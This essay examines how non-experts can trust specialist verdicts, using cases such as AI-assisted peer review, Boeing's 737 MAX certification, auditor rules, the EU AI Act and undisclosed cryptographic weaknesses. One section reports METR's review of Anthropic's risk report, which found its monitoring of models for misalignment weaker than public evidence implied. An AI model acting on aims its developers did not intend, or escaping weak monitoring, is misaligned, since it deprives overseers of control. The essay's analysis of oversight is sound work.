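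In their main example, which they call mutual supervision, people check an AI's criticism and the AI checks people's reviews. Let F be the work of a full review and S the work of checking one. The reviewers' total workload for each paper is then

- 4F with four ordinary reviewers,
- 4F + 4S if four more people check those reviews,
- 2F + 2S if an AI checks two human reviews and two people check one AI critique.

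If a check takes a quarter as long as a full review, the three arrangements take as much work as 4, 5 and 2.5 full reviews. The third arrangement takes less work than ordinary reviewing whenever checking is quicker than reviewing. It still produces four judgments, but two of them start from the same AI critique, so they are less independent than two ordinary reviews.

This happened in a small trial that Wang and colleagues ran with ChatGPT-5.1 and one rejected conference paper. The original reviewers had rated the paper 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. Four new people who worked from the AI's critique rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, possibly because the critique drew their attention to the same points. The AI flagged problems in all four original reviews, but none in its own critique when the researchers had it check that too.

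All four new people found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, though one thought it made the result worse. The chair noticed no clear change in difficulty and rejected the paper again. The trial used one paper and had no right answer to compare with, so it shows that people can follow the procedure but not that the procedure leads to better decisions.

In a hospital, a similar rule would limit the harm a badly chosen judge could do. If a cardiologist objects that the dosing report ignores a side effect, someone else would have to confirm the omission before the objection could block the dose. That person might not need to know any cardiology, because the side effect may be listed on page 40. The patients' representative would decide how much the side effect matters.

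### Panels that question the experts

Laypeople could also question the specialists in person. Juries do something close to this when they listen to lawyers question expert witnesses. But Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* cites research in which jurors tended to trust a show of confidence more than real expertise.

Oregon has tried giving citizens more time and letting them ask the questions. In 2010 its Citizens' Initiative Review brought together 24 randomly selected voters for five days to examine a ballot measure on longer minimum prison sentences. They questioned campaigners from both sides and outside experts, then wrote a short statement for the state's official voters' pamphlet. Twenty-one of the panelists opposed the measure, but it passed with about 57% of the vote. This difference doesn't show that the panel was better than the electorate at judging experts, because a ballot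 measure has no reference answer to check the votes against.

Nguyen doubts that discussion can teach laypeople enough to judge technical questions. No realistic panel would have time to learn enough statistics, climatology and computer modelling to see why climate models are convincing. A hospital's panel would probably be more useful for asking who pays a specialist, what evidence would change the specialist's mind, and whether anyone has spoken to the patients who dropped out.

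The hospital could test how well its panel chooses between experts by showing it old disputes between two cardiologists that later evidence settled, and counting how often it sides with the one who was right. If the panel does no better than chance, the board should use it for questions about values and not to settle disputes between specialists.

### When openness makes experts worse

Many of these measures require routers and specialists to reveal more about their work. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long warned that such demands can backfire. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she sets two tests for any system of accountability. Such a system should make people's work more trustworthy and give non-experts evidence they can use to decide whom to trust.

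O'Neill thinks many systems fail one test or both. School exams can distort the teaching they are supposed to measure. Doctors have to give patients consent forms so complicated that a signature proves little. She also observes that accountability grew for 20 or 30 years while polls generally showed falling trust. This doesn't prove that one caused the other, and she accepts that real misconduct explains some of the decline.

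O'Neill calls for "more intelligent accountability" but leaves each field to work out the details. A hospital that published a 2,000-line log of its router's choices would probably fail her second test. It would do better to report that 12 of 300 test questions went to the wrong field and to explain how it chose the questions.

Nguyen develops one of O'Neill's arguments into a more serious objection. Experts often have reasons that outsiders can't understand without training. If experts must justify themselves to the public, they may invent acceptable reasons for what they were going to do anyway. Under closer supervision, they may avoid any choice they can't explain. Eventually they may adopt the public's measure of success as their own, and so stop using much of their expertise.

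For example, Charity Navigator, which rates charities, long judged them mainly by how little they spent on running costs. The measure looked sensible to donors but pushed charities to employ too few people. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it could look like a failure.

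Something similar could happen with the missed visits. A manager can more easily justify sending a question about missing data to a statistician than to a cardiologist on a hunch that the patients were ill. If the board demands a convincing reason for every assignment, the manager will learn to make the obvious choice, even in cases like this one where it is wrong.

Nguyen still thinks transparency is often necessary, because secrecy also helps corruption. He finds transparency easiest to defend when the experts lack some of the expertise a decision requires. For example, software developers who build a program to predict reoffending are not experts on fairness, and doctors are not experts on what their patients value. This suggests the hospital should be fully open about how much risk it accepts, but give the router more freedom in choosing a cardiologist.

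He also distinguishes between demanding an expert's reasons and checking the results. Checking results interferes less because experts can choose their own methods. Seeded questions and outside judges both check results. However, laypeople may pick the wrong results to check, for the same reason they struggle to pick experts. A router whose contract depends on seeded questions may also neglect the kinds of question with no known answer. Changing the tests regularly and adding outside judges would reduce this problem but not remove it.

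Other philosophers disagree about how much openness to ask for. Stephen John had argued against openness in science communication, and Moore (2018) replies that experts' distrust of laypeople matters at least as much as laypeople's distrust of experts. He recalls doctors who defended withholding information from patients partly because of unsubstantiated fears of suicide. A router's complaint that the board wouldn't understand its reasons may be just as unfounded.

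*Glass Hospitals* argues that trust in medical experts shouldn't rest on a general norm of transparency. *Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency* adds that openness about values can mean several things, each of which can backfire in its own way.

As a compromise, the router could explain its reasons to outside specialists, who can follow them, while the board sees test results and facts such as who paid whom. The router can then still use expertise, but the board has to trust the outside specialists.

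### Who chooses the auditors?

Nguyen makes the same point about regulators. If the public can't follow their reasoning, it must either trust them or make them explain it in simpler terms, so appointing them only moves the problem up a level. Laux notes that auditors may also go easy on the companies that hire them, hoping to be hired again. Someone would still have to choose whoever audits the auditors.

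Some chains of trust end in something everyone can see, such as a working reactor or a bridge that stays up. Nguyen draws on Kitcher's idea that trust can pass from engineers to materials scientists and on to physicists, because at each step the fields overlap enough for one group to judge the next. But Nguyen also describes Millgram's worry that even a well-educated expert in one field can't tell real experts from fake ones in another. If Millgram is right, a chain can fail wherever two neighboring fields have little in common. A cardiologist who has run trials with statisticians is better able to judge them than one who has never worked with any.

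The board can also test an auditor without expert help. It could take 200 old questions, assign each to a specialist at random, and present the assignments as the work of a new router. An auditor who finds nothing wrong with them is not worth paying. This test would expose only very poor auditors, since one who passes could still miss a router's subtler mistakes. Auditors of similar skill could check one another's work for such misses, which is close to what Laux recommends.

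The regress can therefore stop for questions whose outcomes laypeople can see. For other questions it continues, but it can become less harmful at each level. For example, if there is a 20% chance that the router is bad and a 20% chance that an auditor would miss this, the chance of a bad router going unnoticed is 4%.

| | Failures are independent | Half the time, everyone succeeds or fails together |
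|---|---|---|
| Router alone | 20% | 20% |
| Router and one auditor | 4% | 12% |
| Router and two auditors | 0.8% | 10.4% |

The figures give the chance that a bad router goes unnoticed. In the last column, adding auditors can never bring it below 10%, because half the time that the router is bad, all the auditors fail too. This could happen if the AI's vendor recommended them all or if they all check with the same AI model. A second auditor from the vendor's list would lower the risk by less than two percentage points. Replacing the first auditor with one whose failures are independent of the router's would lower it by eight points. The board should therefore ask someone with no ties to the vendor, such as a patients' group, to appoint the auditor.

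## How have existing systems of relying on specialists fared?

Many organisations act on verdicts they can't fully check. Auditors sign accounts containing valuations they couldn't have made themselves, and aviation regulators approve aircraft that others designed and tested. The table shows who does what in five such systems.

| System | Who chooses the judges | Who judges | Who checks the judges |
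|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of US public companies | The auditor | Valuers, actuaries and engineers | The auditor, and sometimes a regulator's inspectors |
| Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing's own engineers | The US aviation regulator |
| Oversight under the EU's AI Act | The organisation using the AI | Anyone it considers competent | National authorities |
| Reviews of an AI company's risk report | The company | An outside evaluator | Readers, using whatever is public |
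| Secret weaknesses in cryptography | AI companies and the US government | Government specialists | People with access to secret information |

### Auditors who can't value an oil field

Company accounts often contain figures that an accountant can't judge, such as the value of an oil field or the future cost of a pension scheme. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US public companies, has a standard, *AS 1210*, for hiring outside specialists. It defines a specialist as a person or firm with special skill or knowledge in a field other than accounting or auditing. The auditor must assess whether the specialist is competent in that field and whether any job, investment, contract or family tie links them to the audited company. If such a tie affects the specialist's objectivity, the auditor must either check the specialist's data, assumptions and methods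 more thoroughly or hire someone else.

PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) explains that different rules apply to specialists who work for the audited company and those who work for the audit firm. Even with a company's own specialist, according to CFO Dive, the auditor has to decide whether the work is good enough evidence for the figure in the accounts, but doesn't have to repeat it or make sure it follows every technical convention of the field. This is easier for a layperson. For example, an accountant who knows no geology can still check that the engineers received the right production data, or compare last year's forecast with what the wells produced.

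The current rules apply to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020. The PCAOB adopted them because companies were using more estimates that required specialists, and it had found through its oversight that audit firms handled specialists' work in different ways. It warned that auditors who supervised this work poorly were more likely to miss serious errors.

Miller Energy, a small American company, bought oil and gas properties in Alaska for less than $5 million and then reported their value as $480 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, most of that figure came from a petroleum engineers' report that didn't estimate what the properties would sell for. The company also counted some equipment twice. The auditor, KPMG, approved the accounts, and in 2017 it paid over $6.2 million to settle charges that included failing to staff the audit properly. Even if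 the engineers were right about the oil, the accounts would still have been wrong, because the company treated their report as an estimate of the properties' sale value.

PCAOB inspectors found that in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. These figures cover every kind of fault, and the inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. An investor who reads a clean audit opinion can infer that the auditor was supposed to vet the specialists, but not that anyone else has repeated their calculations.

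### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the work for it. Boeing chose and paid the roughly 1,500 people in its authorised unit, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 oversaw them.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor. Faulty readings from that sensor triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

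During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the documents Boeing submitted had never evaluated MCAS as a whole. The FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. As with the missed visits in the dosing report, people could judge their own parts correctly without anyone judging how the parts worked together.

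Some people at Boeing had seen evidence of the danger in a 2012 simulator test, when a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The US House transportation committee found in 2020 that some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but it found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

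The US Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process for the 737 MAX, but that weaknesses in the process had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in two fatal crashes. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA let it keep flying, with new instructions for pilots, while Boeing worked on the software. Engineers could estimate the number of crashes, but deciding how much risk to accept in the meantime was a value judgment, and passengers had no say in it.

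Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer selects for this work, and manufacturers face penalties for interfering with these employees. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the approval of certain critical design features. However, manufacturers still pay the employees who do this work. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation against them, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

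A passenger in 2018 had good reason to trust airliners because they rarely crashed. But that record came from earlier designs and couldn't show how closely anyone had examined MCAS. Anyone could have asked who paid the engineers and how many people checked their work, but the answers would have shown only that the checks might be weak.

### A law that requires competence without saying in what

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies which expertise suits which question. A hospital could assign one cardiologist to oversee its dosing system, and neither article would require it to consult a statistician as well.

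Laux noticed this gap in the drafts of the law. He accepted that a law covering every field might be unable to be more specific, and expected technical standards to supply some of the detail. But the 20 AI standards that one international committee had published by August 2023 didn't explain how to make oversight effective. One of them calls for "a qualified human in the loop" to authorise automated decisions.

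Nobody can judge how well these duties work, because they don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review gives both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

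*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework dated March 2026, divides oversight into at least three layers. People in the first layer correct individual outputs as they appear, those in the second look for patterns over time and redesign the system, and those in the third enforce laws and contracts. In its example of an AI that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses while a clinical safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the AI's performance.

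These layers divide the work by role and timescale, so they don't determine which field a question belongs to. The framework lists "Who is qualified to perform this oversight?" as an open question. It includes a template for recording who oversees what, and a hospital could add the kind of expertise each question needs. But the framework's test of oversight is whether harm becomes less likely or less severe, which a list of qualified staff can't show.

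Once the duties apply, a patient who learns that a hospital complies with Article 26 can infer that it has assigned someone to oversee the AI. To find out whether that person can judge the dose, the patient would have to ask what they trained in and which questions they refer to others.

### Reviewers who see what the public can't

AI companies assess the risks of their own models, and some let outsiders review the results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic gives this information to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions. The evaluators should understand how tests of AI can go wrong, own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. One of them is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced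 AI.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend, posed little risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the report's internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

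The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), does cover monitoring and its limitations in an appendix, but readers who saw only the public evidence would probably have rated the monitoring too highly.

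Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and the company had the right to redact or block their review. Anthropic did neither, although METR made some minor changes after receiving the company's comments.

A METR team whose much wider access gave it more evidence published two further documents in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main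 conclusions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic, so a layperson can probably give its agreement more weight than that of a reviewer who approves everything. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. But nobody has measured how often METR is right, and for catastrophic risks there may be no safe way to find out.

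The power to block a review matters most when the public doesn't know how many reviews a company has commissioned. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each reviewer is independently right 80% of the time. If the company commissions one review and it is favourable, the model is 80% likely to be safe. If the company commissions three, blocks any unfavourable ones and publishes a favourable one, the chance is only

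0.992 / (0.992 + 0.488) = 67%,

because at least one of the three reviewers would approve a safe model 99.2% of the time and an unsafe one 48.8% of the time. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this. A company could rule it out by announcing every review when it commissions it.

### A discovery that almost nobody can check

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. They described no immediate threat to the public, named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

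Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed the discovery, which its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). But the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse didn't explain how anyone had checked it. He referred questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, to the NSA.

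We can therefore infer little about how many organisations have checked the discovery from how many vouch for it. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, who said his firm had been briefed but couldn't give all the details. Cloudflare and the British agency may both be repeating what someone told them, like the followers of Goldman's guru. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is stronger evidence, although they haven't announced whether they found the same ones. Both have also brought forward their own switch to the new standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. Switching early is expensive, which suggests that they take the threat seriously.

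Outside specialists could infer more from the NSA's advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared it with the agency's earlier recommendations and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used group of algorithms, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He thought RSA, an older method, might be good enough for now. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin reached a similar view in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), but he relied on Valsorda's reading, so his is only partly a second opinion. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. A layperson had to choose between advice based on secret evidence that couldn't be explained and reasoning that was explained but done without seeing that evidence.

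Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the experts who could have helped were mostly silent. He says those who knew the details had promised to keep them secret. NIST, the US agency responsible for civilian cryptography standards, issued a short statement that named no algorithms. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. He also worries that organisations will rush their upgrades and break important systems.

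A hospital would still have to decide how quickly to act. The NSA's advice was for networks that protect national secrets, some of which, as SMBlog points out, must stay secret for 75 years or more. An adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. This hardly matters for someone's shopping history, but a patient might not want anyone to read a psychiatric record in 20 years. Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. Neither a cardiologist nor the NSA is likely to work out what all this means for a hospital.

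Sometimes people can confirm a discovery without learning the method. If an attack were practical to carry out, outsiders could publish a test key, and the discoverers could prove the attack works by recovering the secret number behind it. Anyone could check the answer with ordinary software, much as people could run the checks on the Riemann proof without understanding it. But the test would reveal which algorithm was vulnerable, which the companies and governments don't want to disclose, and it wouldn't work if the attack is not yet practical.

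### Weaknesses the systems share

People who know enough to judge a company's work often depend on that company. The engineers authorised to judge Boeing's work were its employees, and audited companies pay the auditors who hire the specialists. Anthropic excludes evaluators who depend on it financially, but it still chooses its evaluators and controls what they see and publish. Banning all such ties could leave nobody who knows enough to judge. A hospital could instead have an independent body choose and pay the specialists who check an AI vendor's work, under a contract that the vendor can't end because it dislikes their findings.

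Some of the most damaging mistakes involved questions that nobody was responsible for answering. At Boeing, nobody with the authority to stop certification examined MCAS as a whole. At Miller Energy, the engineers estimated the oil and the accountants recorded a price, but nobody established whether the engineers' figure could be used as the price. Assigning someone to every question on a list wouldn't have prevented either mistake, because the question that mattered wasn't on the list. One remedy is to make a named person responsible for asking what each verdict leaves out. If a hospital had done this with the dosing report, that person might have asked the statistician what would happen if the missed visits were related to the drug.

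Organisations also tend to treat a title as proof of competence on the question at hand. KPMG's staff were qualified auditors, but the Securities and Exchange Commission faulted the firm for how it staffed the audit of an oil company. *AS 1210* guards against this by requiring auditors to assess a specialist's skill in the particular field, although it exempts income tax and information technology because it counts them as specialised areas of auditing. Article 26 requires only the "necessary" competence, so a hospital can assume that any senior doctor has it.

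### How much a single case can prove

The 737 MAX shows that delegated certification can fail, but not how often it fails or whether the FAA would have done better alone. Investigators examined that aircraft because it crashed. The same system had approved many aircraft that didn't crash, and nobody studied those as closely. Knowing the outcome can also make it easy for investigators to see which warning mattered, though the people involved may have had hundreds of others to consider.

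Counting crashes wouldn't show whether delegation makes airliners less safe either. Suppose delegation doubled the chance that a new type of airliner had a fatal design fault, from 1% to 2%. Researchers would need about 2,300 types certified under each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more types than manufacturers have ever built.

None of these five systems has had a randomised trial like MASAI, which compared two ways of assigning radiologists to mammograms. The two AI cases are also only weeks old, so nobody knows yet whether METR judged the risk correctly or how serious the cryptographic weaknesses are.

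Frequent, minor faults can provide evidence sooner than rare disasters. In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for some individual aircraft again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. If inspectors later looked equally hard for faults in aircraft from both sets of weeks, they could compare Boeing's judgment with the FAA's on similar work. But Boeing's staff would know whose week it was, so they might take more care in some weeks.
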